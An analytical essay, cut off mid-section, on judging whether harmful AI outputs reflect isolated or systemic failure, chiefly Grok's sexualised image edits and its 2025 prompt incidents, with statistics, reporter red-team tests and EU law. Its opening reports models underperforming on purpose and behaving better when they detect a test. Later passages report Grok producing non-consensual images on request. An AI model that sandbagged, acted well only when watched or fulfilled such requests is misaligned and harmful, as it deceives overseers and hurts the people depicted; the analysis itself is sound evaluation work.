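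It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models did, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), researchers told models that they were being evaluated. The models then distorted information less and took fewer risky actions, but they also became slightly more likely to underperform on purpose. An assessor could therefore underestimate both how badly a model behaves and how capable it is, and the second error would undermine the capability limits that laboratories rely on.

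Some researchers instead alter a model's internal activity to make it less aware of the test, and see whether it behaves worse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cautions that this may also weaken the model's tendency to refuse requests. If so, worse behaviour would not show that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test.

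A test can still be useful when the model recognises it as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a task looks suspicious and the same tasks occur in real use, the model will be equally suspicious there. This probably applies to most requests to undress someone in a photograph, because they look the same whether a tester or a user sends them. Test recognition is more worrying with agents, which may behave well only while they believe someone is checking.

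### What a test before launch can catch

Tests should catch any harm that results from a sizeable share of the requests a developer can foresee. xAI could have measured how often Grok fulfilled a plain request to undress someone, using realistic wording from the requests that had been reaching the @Grok account since the summer of 2025. With enough recorded conversations, a company can also estimate how often rarer failures will occur, down to a few times in 100,000 messages, as long as the new product resembles the old one. Its forecasts of failures rarer than that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

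xAI could not have learned from testing how many people would join in after Musk posted his bikini picture on 31 December. Testers also cannot count on finding a coded phrase that users have yet to invent, or misbehaviour that a model shows only when it detects no sign of a test. To catch these, a developer has to keep checking samples of real outputs after release.

Some harms, such as a model helping someone release a deadly virus, are so severe that even one case is too many. Even if a model passes every test, developers cannot feasibly run enough tests to rule out a single case among billions of requests. Justifying its release therefore requires stronger evidence, for example that the model lacks the necessary knowledge even with its safeguards removed.

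## When repeated harmful outputs show a systemic failure

Even a carefully tested image generator will produce some harmful pictures once enough people use it. A collection of bad examples therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether a small number got past good safeguards or the product routinely produces such pictures.

### The case that the failures are isolated

A large number of harmful outputs can mislead, because it may be a small share of the total. By January 2026 one researcher had catalogued almost 500 cases of image abuse with Grok, according to the online publication Indicator. If those had been the only cases among the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account made in 11 days, the harm rate would have been about one in 9,000, which many developers would accept.

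Screenshots are also a biased sample, because people share the most shocking results and rarely post ordinary edits, such as removing a passer-by from a holiday photo, or requests that Grok refused.

Some users also work hard to get harmful results. Elon Musk made this argument in a statement that *Elon Musk denies claims Grok generated illegal child sexual content* (Etyang, 2026) dates to 14 January. Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* reproduces the statement, in which Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. He said that Grok makes images only when users request them and refuses to make illegal ones. "There may be times when adversarial hacking of Grok prompts does something unexpected," he wrote, adding that the company fixes such bugs immediately.

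An X spokesperson had already told reporters that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it (TechSpot, 2026). In July xAI went further and sued a user over child sexual abuse material while itself facing lawsuits over the same problem, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports.

The best evidence for the role of determined users is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a Delft University of Technology study of public conversations with Grok from February and March 2026. Nine users accounted for 20% of the confirmed cases in which Grok sexualised a picture of someone.

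Musk's statement covers less than it seems to, though. TechRadar objected that he was denying something nobody had alleged, since the complaints were not about fully nude images of minors. His statement also leaves out the adult women in most of the pictures. Both the user who requests an image and the developer whose tool produces it can be to blame. Evidence can settle whether it took "hacking" to get these pictures.

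### What the counts of Grok's images measure

A raw count of harmful outputs shows very little without a denominator, a definition and a sampling method. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts of 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, according to Conger and colleagues. If the same share had been sexualised in both periods, the number of sexualised images would have risen 14-fold even with no change in the model or its safeguards. The definition matters because some studies count a woman in a swimsuit as sexualised and others do not. The sampling method matters because a collection built from complaints will consist almost entirely of abuse.

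The most quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The organisation took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation that scales these counts up to the roughly 4.62 million images Grok made in that period. Each image in the sample stands for about 231, which gives roughly 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 that seemed to show children.

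Another random sample of the same size would have given slightly different totals. The usual formula for the error, where *p* is the share found and *n* the size of the sample, gives for the images of children:

*p* = 101 / 20,000 = 0.00505

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) ≈ 0.0005

95% interval = *p* ± 1.96 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0041 to 0.0060

Multiplying this by 4.62 million gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 sexualised images of children. The same calculation gives 2.97 to 3.03 million sexualised images in total. The margin of error is 1% either way for the total but 19% for the images of children, because that estimate depends on 101 pictures. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 sexualised images of children, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, and the true number could be several thousand lower through sampling error alone.

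The interval is also valid only if the classification was correct. In Fontana and colleagues' study, an AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as abusive, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526, so a count based on the flags alone would have been 73% too high. Such errors distort counts of rare categories the most. If a classifier mistook one in 300 of the sexualised adults in the Center's sample for a child, it would add about 43 false cases to a true count of perhaps 60. It could also miss children, since many 17-year-olds look like adults.

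The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualized Grok images does not measure consent. The Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so the total mixes altered photographs of strangers with images of invented people and pictures that users wanted of themselves. But an AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

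Conger and colleagues used a much bigger sample, 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million. Sampling error is negligible with so many images, but the estimate still depends on the definition of "sexualised" and on whether those seven days resemble the other two days.

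Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, the full report from AI Forensics. Of these, 53% showed someone in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini.

| Count | Sample | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised men, women and children | 65% |
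| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with an image | 19 February to 27 March | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

Much of the gap between 65% and 41% exists because the lower figure leaves out men. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same was true of the Center's sample, about 53% of its images were of sexualised women. The remaining 12 points are probably due to the *Times* using a stricter definition, since its reporters describe their estimate as conservative.

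Bouchaud's 53% can't show that Grok was already making these pictures in that proportion before Musk's post. Grok made about 35,000 images a day before 31 December and an average of about 490,000 a day afterwards, so if his sample reflects that volume, most of it comes from the last two days.

The counts of children differ more. Bouchaud used an AI model to pick out images of people who looked 18 or younger, then identified 30 by hand that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The Center also counted boys, sexual poses and fluids, and its sample covered more of the surge.

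Other figures vary even more widely. The AI detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator, while the Center's total works out at 190 a minute. But Copyleaks watched only part of the stream and deliberately counted conservatively. TechSpot reported another researcher's estimate that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

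The 3% that Fontana and colleagues found is not comparable with the 65%, so the difference does not show an improvement. Their definition is much narrower, because it requires a user to have asked Grok to sexualise a real person. They also collected all their data after X's January restrictions and had no matching data from before, so they do not say whether the abuse rose or fell. They studied only conversations in which Grok made an image, so their figure cannot show how often Grok refused.

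Still, the counts rule out the claim that abusive images were rare exceptions. Even if nine out of ten of the images that Conger and colleagues counted were harmless, consensual or of invented people, that would leave 180,000 abusive images in nine days. That is about 4% of everything Grok's account posted, and hundreds of times the rate that the 500 catalogued cases would imply. But the counts don't show whether the cause was a single broken filter or a systemic failure.

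### Steady rates and sudden bursts

Factory engineers faced a version of this question a century ago. Walter Shewhart, at the American research laboratory Bell Labs, noticed that the output of any process varies a little from day to day. A bottling machine, for example, overfills some bottles because of vibration, temperature and wear. These influences are always present and are called common causes. If a nozzle cracks, the machine suddenly overfills far more bottles. The crack is a special cause, something new that an engineer can find and fix.

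Replacing the cracked nozzle fixes that fault, but reducing the everyday variation requires a better machine. A manager who treats every slightly bad day as a special event will keep adjusting a machine that has not changed, which often makes the results more erratic.

Shewhart's tool for telling them apart was the control chart. For harmful outputs, a company would inspect a random sample each day and plot the harm rate. It would then draw a line at the average rate, *p̄*, and limits on either side of it:

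limits = *p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of outputs inspected each day. If nothing has changed, the rate should fall outside the limits on only about three days in 1,000.

Suppose a company inspects 10,000 outputs a day and finds an average of 50 harmful ones. The limits are then about 29 and 71, so a day with 65 needs no separate explanation. If the count jumps to 300 after an update and returns to 50 when the company withdraws it, the update was almost certainly a special cause. But if the count stays between 29 and 71 for months, the product's normal operation yields about 50 harmful outputs in every 10,000. The company could investigate each one, find a slightly different prompt every time and call them all isolated, but the product would continue to produce harmful outputs at the same rate.

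A flat line on the chart doesn't show that a process is sound, because a process can produce harmful outputs at a steady rate. Common causes correspond closely to systemic failure. A special cause often means an isolated failure, but not always. If bad updates keep reaching the public because nobody tests them, each burst of harmful outputs has its own cause, but the lack of testing is systemic.

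Fontana and colleagues published a daily series for Grok that can be used for a rough version of this check. It covers 50,041 conversations over 37 days, or about 1,350 a day, with an average harm rate of 3.05%. That puts the limits at about 1.6% and 4.5%. The rate was in the low single digits on most days, above 4% on several, and slightly above 6% on one. The day above 6% is outside the limits unless it had fewer than about 300 conversations, so something unusual may have happened then. The other days look mostly like a steady process that kept producing abusive images weeks after X's fix.

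The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but one persistent user can make 20 requests in an evening and push up the whole day's rate. The true limits are therefore wider, and the 6% day may be less unusual than it looks.

It also matters whether the company plots the number of abusive images or the share of requests fulfilled. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a tool to undress someone in a photo, and it fulfills 800 of the requests. A celebrity then makes the trend famous, daily requests rise to 100,000, and the tool fulfills 80,000. The number of abusive images rises a hundredfold, while the share of requests fulfilled stays at 80%. The celebrity is a special cause of the increase in demand, but the safeguard was already weak before it.

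This may well be what happened with Grok. Musk's post and the new edit button can explain why so many more people asked, but not why Grok complied. Only xAI has the records that would show whether Grok was granting such requests at the same rate before Christmas.

### Other evidence of a systemic failure

Outsiders without a daily series can still look at how people obtained the outputs, how many people did so, and what happened after the developer tried to stop them.

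The wording of the requests is often the easiest thing to check. A picture that took an hour of trickery to produce is weak evidence about normal use. On 6 January, more than a week after the companies say they learned of the abuse, Grok was still responding to "put her in a transparent bikini", according to Fortune (2026). Bouchaud found that "put", "remove", "her" and "bikini" were among the most common words in image requests. In several of his examples, a teenager had asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of herself as a ballerina, and men in the replies then asked it to put her in a bikini or a sexual position, which it did. Some users also made coded requests, as the companies told the Canadian investigators, but they plainly did not need to.

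The requests that worked in February and March were more varied. In the Delft study, 60% of the confirmed cases involved making clothes more revealing and 54% involved a sexualised outfit. Some users supplied a second picture of a costume and asked Grok to transfer it, so the words alone would not have looked abusive. These cases are harder to block, and a developer could reasonably call some of them adversarial. But 42% of the confirmed cases involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, which is a well-known misuse.

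A failure that only a handful of people can trigger is more likely to be isolated than one that hundreds trigger. The 1,526 cases in the Delft study involved 839 users. Without the nine most active, there would still have been 1,217 cases, or about 2.4% of the conversations. Banning everyone who did it more than once in the sample would have cut the abuse by more than half, but left 669 cases, each from a different person. So determined users caused many of the cases, as defenders of the isolated-failure position would expect, but the failure also occurred without them.

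Recurrence after a fix is stronger evidence of a systemic failure, because outputs caused by a bug should stop once the developer removes it. After X's mid-January restrictions, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. In the Delft study, only 5% of the confirmed cases involved replacing clothes with swimwear. xAI seems to have blocked bikinis, which had made headlines, and left much of the underlying behaviour unchanged, though no earlier data exist to confirm a shift in the outputs.

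The problem lasted well beyond the spring. Reuters reporters also obtained sexualised images in repeated tests after the restrictions. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, found that Grok was still generating banned content. Musk's promise to fix each bug immediately is hard to reconcile with eight months of harmful outputs.

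Removal was also incomplete. According to Engadget, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and even when X deleted a post, the image could remain available at its direct URL. These are moderation failures rather than model failures, so a better image filter alone would not have solved them.

Failures that look unrelated can share a cause. Bouchaud also found Nazi and ISIS images, which came from requests as blunt as "Replace the Reich flag with the ISIS flag". He took this as a sign that prompts were insufficiently filtered. If he is right, the sexualised images came from weak prompt filtering in general rather than a gap in one rule about clothing.

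This last kind of evidence is easy to misuse, because "poor safety culture" can explain any set of failures after the fact. A proposed root cause is informative only if it identifies a specific control that would have prevented each failure. Ideally, it should also predict where the next failure will appear.

### Grok's text incidents of 2025

xAI had three widely reported problems with Grok's written answers in 2025, and in each case it traced the trouble to a particular change.

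In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company reversed the change once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should because users could inspect the prompt.

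On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for Grok's account on X and said that someone had circumvented its existing code review. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the company promised to publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

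In July, Grok's account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to an update on the night of 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI called the episode an isolated incident and blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model.

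Individually, all three incidents fit the definition of an isolated failure quite well. Each began suddenly and had an identifiable cause, and a control chart would have shown each as a burst. According to xAI, nobody outside the company had to trick Grok in February or May. In July, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, but the company mainly blamed its own update.

xAI's own explanations show that the February and May incidents were nearly the same failure. In February, one employee could change the instructions of Grok, a chatbot with a huge audience, without asking anybody. By May, xAI had a review process, but somebody could get around it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) connected the two incidents at the time.

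The July incident fits less neatly. xAI did not say that anyone had skipped a review, so better approval rules might not have helped. Testing apparently failed, since nobody caught the effect of the old instructions before the update went live. In all three incidents, xAI could change how Grok behaved in public without first checking what the change would do. Requiring a trial of every change on a few hundred ordinary posts would have had a good chance of exposing the problem in May, when Grok was raising South Africa in answers about baseball, and probably in July. In February, a trial would have worked only if it had included a question about misinformation, although a second person reading the new instruction would surely have noticed the problem.

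The July incident was also a repeat failure after a fix. xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May, yet the harmful update stayed up for 16 hours. Publishing the prompts did not fully solve the problem either. The Decoder noted that by April Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said its prompt had not changed. This suggests that the company was also steering Grok in ways outsiders could not inspect.

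Changes to Grok's instructions went straight to a public account, so a weakness that allowed one of these incidents every couple of months needed correcting even if most changes were harmless. The total number of changes still matters here too. If xAI made 500 that year, three disasters would be a failure rate of 0.6%. The July explanation is also in some doubt. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). If the model was partly at fault, the July incident had less in common with the other two.

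On balance, the evidence points to a systemic weakness in how xAI controlled changes during the first half of 2025. The evidence is strong for February and May and moderate for July. Extending the same diagnosis to the sexualised images requires a further inference, because the edit button was a planned product and not a stray line in a prompt. A small safety staff is a plausible but unproven common cause. Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, and a team that small would have struggled to check either prompt changes or new image features.

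### How the European Commission treats a recurring risk

Regulators rarely have a clean daily harm rate, but they can use counts of harmful content and views instead. A recent case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is an example. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission says that millions of scam advertisements generated billions of views in the EU.

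The Commission mentions those totals but bases its case on what it sees as Meta's failure to learn from experience. It argues that Meta already knew about the risk, which had "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual risk reports. According to the Commission, scammers repeatedly used the same tactics, such as AI-generated videos or pictures of public figures appearing to recommend an investment, and Meta did not properly assess them. The Commission also says Meta failed to adapt its measures against fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them.

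This applies the test of recurrence after a fix to a company's paperwork. It is practical because the regulator can use the company's own reports without knowing what share of all advertisements were scams. Four reports in a row that describe the same risk, with no adequate response, are evidence about how the company works, even though any single advertisement might be an isolated failure.

A risk can stay the same despite real effort, because scammers adapt and a company may have to improve its defences every year to keep the risk from growing. An argument from recurrence therefore also has to show that better safeguards were available. The Commission addresses this by listing measures it thinks Meta should put in place, including verifying who is behind an advertisement and exchanging warnings with banks.

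The findings are preliminary. Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission can impose a fine only if it confirms its view in a final decision. The findings also concern advertisements that outsiders placed on a platform, not chatbot outputs. If the reasoning is upheld, it should apply at least as well to Grok in one respect, because the companies' own tool generated the harmful pictures.

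In another respect, the Grok case is harder. X's three reports never mentioned Grok, so the Commission cannot follow the risk from year to year as it could with Meta, whose reports described it. The Commission will have to argue from the omission. If it fails, platforms will have reason to think it is safer to leave a risk out of a report than to describe it and fail to address it.

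## Whether the developer could have prevented the outputs

A developer accused of systemic failure can reply that nobody knows how to build a tool that never produces such outputs. This defence of limited capability is partly true of every image generator on the market, so the dispute is about how much of a particular failure it explains.

### What safeguards cannot do

No known safeguard stops every determined user. Angell and colleagues showed through repeated sampling that a model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer it if people ask often enough. Baldocchi reports in *Defective by Design?* that a group of American senators wrote to six technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and X, in January 2026 to complain that users easily find and share ways around the companies' protections against deepfakes.

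Filters also have to classify a picture without its context. A photograph of a woman in a bikini may be her own holiday picture or a stranger's attempt to humiliate her, and nothing in the image shows whether she agreed to it. Someone who asks a tool to transfer a costume from one picture to another may be harassing a stranger or using a clothes shop's virtual fitting room.

A filter strict enough to catch doubtful cases will refuse more harmless ones. xAI has made this argument in court against Minnesota, which on 1 August 2026 banned apps and websites that let people make sexualised images of others without their consent. The fine is $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), the company says the law could cover shirtless men, people in swimwear and satire. Its example was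 an AI picture of the American politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. That ruling leaves open whether the law is too broad.

These difficulties mostly concern borderline requests. A filter that cannot distinguish satire from abuse may still recognise a plain request to undress a colleague. A developer can also prevent every such output by leaving out the feature. A company that says it could not have prevented the outputs must therefore mean that it could not have done so and still had a product worth offering. Other companies' products are evidence of whether that is true.

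### The same requests to rival products

If a rival's tool refuses a request that the developer's tool fulfils, a workable safeguard probably existed. A fair comparison sends both tools the same requests, since harder wording makes any tool look worse. The tests also have to take place in the same period, because methods improve and companies tighten their filters after a scandal. Finally, both tools have to offer the same function, because a chatbot that cannot edit photographs cannot produce fake nudes from them, whatever its safeguards.

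If every rival had also failed to prevent such outputs, the result would be harder to interpret. The problem might have been too difficult for all of them, or none of them might have tried very hard.

Reuters ran a comparison of this kind in January 2026 and published it on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and made up stories in which that person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

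The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round, from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they wanted the picture in order to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts.

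One reporter told Grok that a male colleague was shy and would not like to see himself in a bikini, but that the picture would make a good office joke. Grok made the picture. The reporter then said that the man had been abused as a child and asked for a more outrageous pose, and Grok made two more. It kept producing sexualised images even after the reporter said that the man had seen them and was crying.

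The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images, usually with a warning about consent.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. Reuters does not say how many requests each rival received, but if it was 55, as for Grok in the first round, a tool that fulfilled one such request in ten would refuse them all only about 0.3% of the time. On the same assumption, the rule of three puts the upper bound on each rival's failure rate at about 5%, so the rivals may well fail occasionally, but far less often than Grok, which failed 82% of the time.

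The reporters had also told Grok that the person in the picture had not consented. A filter normally has to infer this, which is the hardest part of its task, so difficulty in judging context is a poor explanation for Grok's response.

Safeguards may not explain all 24 cases in which Grok did not produce the requested images. Only seven returned a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases, Grok did not reply, returned a generic error, or made pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated.

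### Whether Grok improved between the two rounds

Between the two rounds, the share of requests that Grok fulfilled fell from 82% to 67%. X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed. Reuters could not tell whether the fall came from the model, from company policy or from randomness, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. A standard test for the difference between two shares shows how far randomness could account for it:

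combined share = (45 + 29) / (55 + 43) = 74 / 98 ≈ 0.755

standard error = √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.0875

*z* = (0.818 − 0.674) / 0.0875 ≈ 1.6

The fall has a *p*-value of about 0.10, which means that if Grok had not changed, two rounds of this size would still differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in 20, so the fall is too small to prove a real improvement.

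The result does not rule out a real fall either. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 32. The true uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats every request as independent, although some followed from others in the same conversation. Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the size observed. Slightly bolder wording in the second round could also have lowered the rate without any change to Grok.

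### What Reuters did not test

Reuters' percentages do not measure how often Grok's public use causes harm. The reporters chose their requests to see what Grok would tolerate, and few real users would tell it, as they did, that the person pictured had been abused as a child. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which Grok might have refused. Most of the reporters were men, but the pictures that caused the outcry were mostly of women.

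The timing of the test also slightly favors the rivals, because by mid-January every AI company had seen the scandal and had good reason to check its own filters. It seems unlikely that three companies built these refusals from nothing in a few weeks, but a test from before Christmas would have been better evidence of what xAI could have done before it launched the edit button.

A more serious gap is that the published results include no harmless requests, so a tool that refused to edit any photograph of a person would have got a perfect score. Reuters could have tested whether the rivals' filters also blocked harmless edits by adding another 50 requests, such as brightening a face or replacing a winter coat with a raincoat. Until someone does this, the comparison shows that rivals could prevent these images, but not how much usefulness they gave up to do it.

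### Restrictions that xAI did impose

xAI's own product provides another comparison, because the company restricted image editing for some people and in some places but not others.

On 8 January, xAI limited Grok's image creation in public replies to paying users. This is the weakest evidence that it could have prevented the outputs, because a company can withhold a function from non-paying users without being able to recognise abusive requests. The limit shows only that xAI could switch the function off for many people at short notice.

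The difference between the public account and the chatbot is better evidence of whether the developer could have prevented the outputs. After X's announcement of 14 January, Reuters found that the public @Grok account no longer produced sexualised images in such large numbers, while the chatbot still made them on request. Both used the same image model. Long private conversations may be harder to filter than short public posts, but a request to put a friend's sister in a purple bikini is equally easy to recognise in either.

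X also promised to block images of real people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". This requires a way to recognise the requests or the pictures, and a rule about which countries to apply the block in, which is the easy part. If the block works in one country, the company could use it in others, so any pictures it still allows there reflect its policy rather than the limits of its technology.

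All this assumes that the blocks worked, which is uncertain. According to Baldocchi, the Associated Press found that a free account in California could still be used to make non-consensual images of other people. A block that sometimes fails is weaker evidence that the developer could have prevented the outputs, although haste may also explain the failures.

xAI's enforcement figures suggest that it could recognise some of the worst material, at least after the event. In its dispute with Minnesota it said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts for child-exploitation images and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for such cases. Detection afterwards is easier, since staff have time to look at a picture and may have a complaint to guide them. But any part of that process that is automatic could in principle run before the user sees the image.

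xAI could reply that a crude block is much easier to build than a precise one. Switching off a feature for everyone in a country takes a change of settings, while separating harassment from a virtual fitting room takes a good classifier, which is a program that sorts requests or pictures into categories. On this view, the partial restrictions show only that the company had a blunt instrument and was reluctant to use it.

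This is a fair answer to the payment limit, but a crude block still prevents the output. A company that has one is weighing the harmless uses it would lose against the abuse it would stop. That loss can be small if the block covers only changes to the clothes of people in someone else's photographs. xAI's block was not especially crude either. It stopped most bikinis but not leotards, so the company had apparently managed to single out one type of garment.

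The blocks that existed in mid-January don't seem to have required any discovery that was unavailable before the launch. X announced them only 17 days after the companies say they learned of the abuse. Even so, they may not have been ready in December.

### How a cut-off can be a choice

A classifier typically gives each request or picture a score, such as an estimated probability that it is abusive, and the tool blocks everything above a cut-off. Suppose a photo editor receives 40,000 requests to undress someone in a week, along with 4 million harmless requests. The same imperfect classifier could produce any of these results (the numbers are invented):

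| Cut-off | Abusive requests blocked | Abusive images made | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 12,000 | 4,000 (0.1%) |
| Middle | 95% | 2,000 | 40,000 (1%) |
| Strict | 99.5% | 200 | 240,000 (6%) |

No filter is perfect at any cut-off, but a developer that picks the lenient one could have prevented 10,000 of the 12,000 abusive images by picking the middle one. That would have caused 36,000 more wrong refusals, or between three and four for each abusive image prevented. Moving from the middle to the strict cut-off causes about 111 more wrong refusals per image prevented. A developer that stays in the middle therefore acts as if one abusive image were worse than four wrong refusals but not as bad as 111.

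The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that a request is abusive, *H* the harm if the tool fulfils an abusive request, and *B* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking is the better option when the expected harm exceeds the expected cost:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If an abusive picture is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the tool should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being abusive. A company that blocks only above 50% is treating the two mistakes as equally bad. This rule assumes that the tool's scores are accurate probabilities, which the developer has to check. People will also disagree about how much worse an abusive picture is than a wrong refusal. But a user whose harmless edit is refused can usually reword the request or open another program, while the woman in an abusive picture has no similar way to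 avoid the harm.

The quality of the classifier is a matter of capability, because a better one would make fewer mistakes of both kinds at every cut-off. A developer can also get better results from the same classifier by changing the product, for example by using the strict cut-off for photographs of people that the user did not upload and the lenient one for landscapes.

Regulators can get this balance wrong too. At Minnesota's rate, the 2,000 images that pass the middle cut-off would cost the company $1 billion, and those that pass the strict cut-off would still cost it $100 million. In xAI's example, 100,000 unlawful images would cost $50 billion. Penalties this large may lead a company to withdraw a feature even if most people use it harmlessly.

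### Reasonable, effective and appropriate measures

The EU's Digital Services Act allows for imperfect safeguards, but mitigation must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. The European Commission applies this standard to how a product works as well as to individual posts. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes preliminary findings from November about TikTok's recommendation system, which may show people one video after another about sadness or body image. In the Commission's view, TikTok did not adequately assess or address that risk.

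In Britain, Ofcom describes its job as judging whether services have taken "appropriate steps" to protect people from illegal content. Its investigation of X reached the stage of making that judgment in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The remaining questions concern X's handling of illegal content and its systems for reports and complaints. If Ofcom provisionally finds a failure, X can respond before the final decision.

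### The EU ban on nudification tools

The most specific legal test is in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. It bans two types of AI system from the market. The first is a system intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The second is a system for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and which lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. The developer must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), so it was not yet in force when Grok's edit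 button was released.

The European Union's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, define adequate measures as ones that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Comparison with rivals is therefore part of the legal test, but matching them is not enough if the system keeps producing the images. The recitals mention refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, and systems for detecting and reporting abuse. A developer must also expect people to try to get around these measures, so it cannot use "adversarial users" as an excuse if their methods were foreseeable and required no significant technical modification.

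Under the recitals, legitimate red-teaming for child abuse material is compatible with the ban where national law provides a defence. A developer in a country with such a defence has less excuse for not knowing whether its safeguards work.

However, the ban on adult images is narrower than the public argument about Grok. It covers realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity or of intimate parts, such as genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts. It leaves out partly nude pictures in which none of these are visible, in part to protect uses such as virtual fitting rooms. Most of the bikini pictures that Reuters describes therefore seem lawful under this ban, though any that show a transparent bikini might not be. A company could comply with the ban while still fulfilling many of the reporters' requests.

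### Defective products

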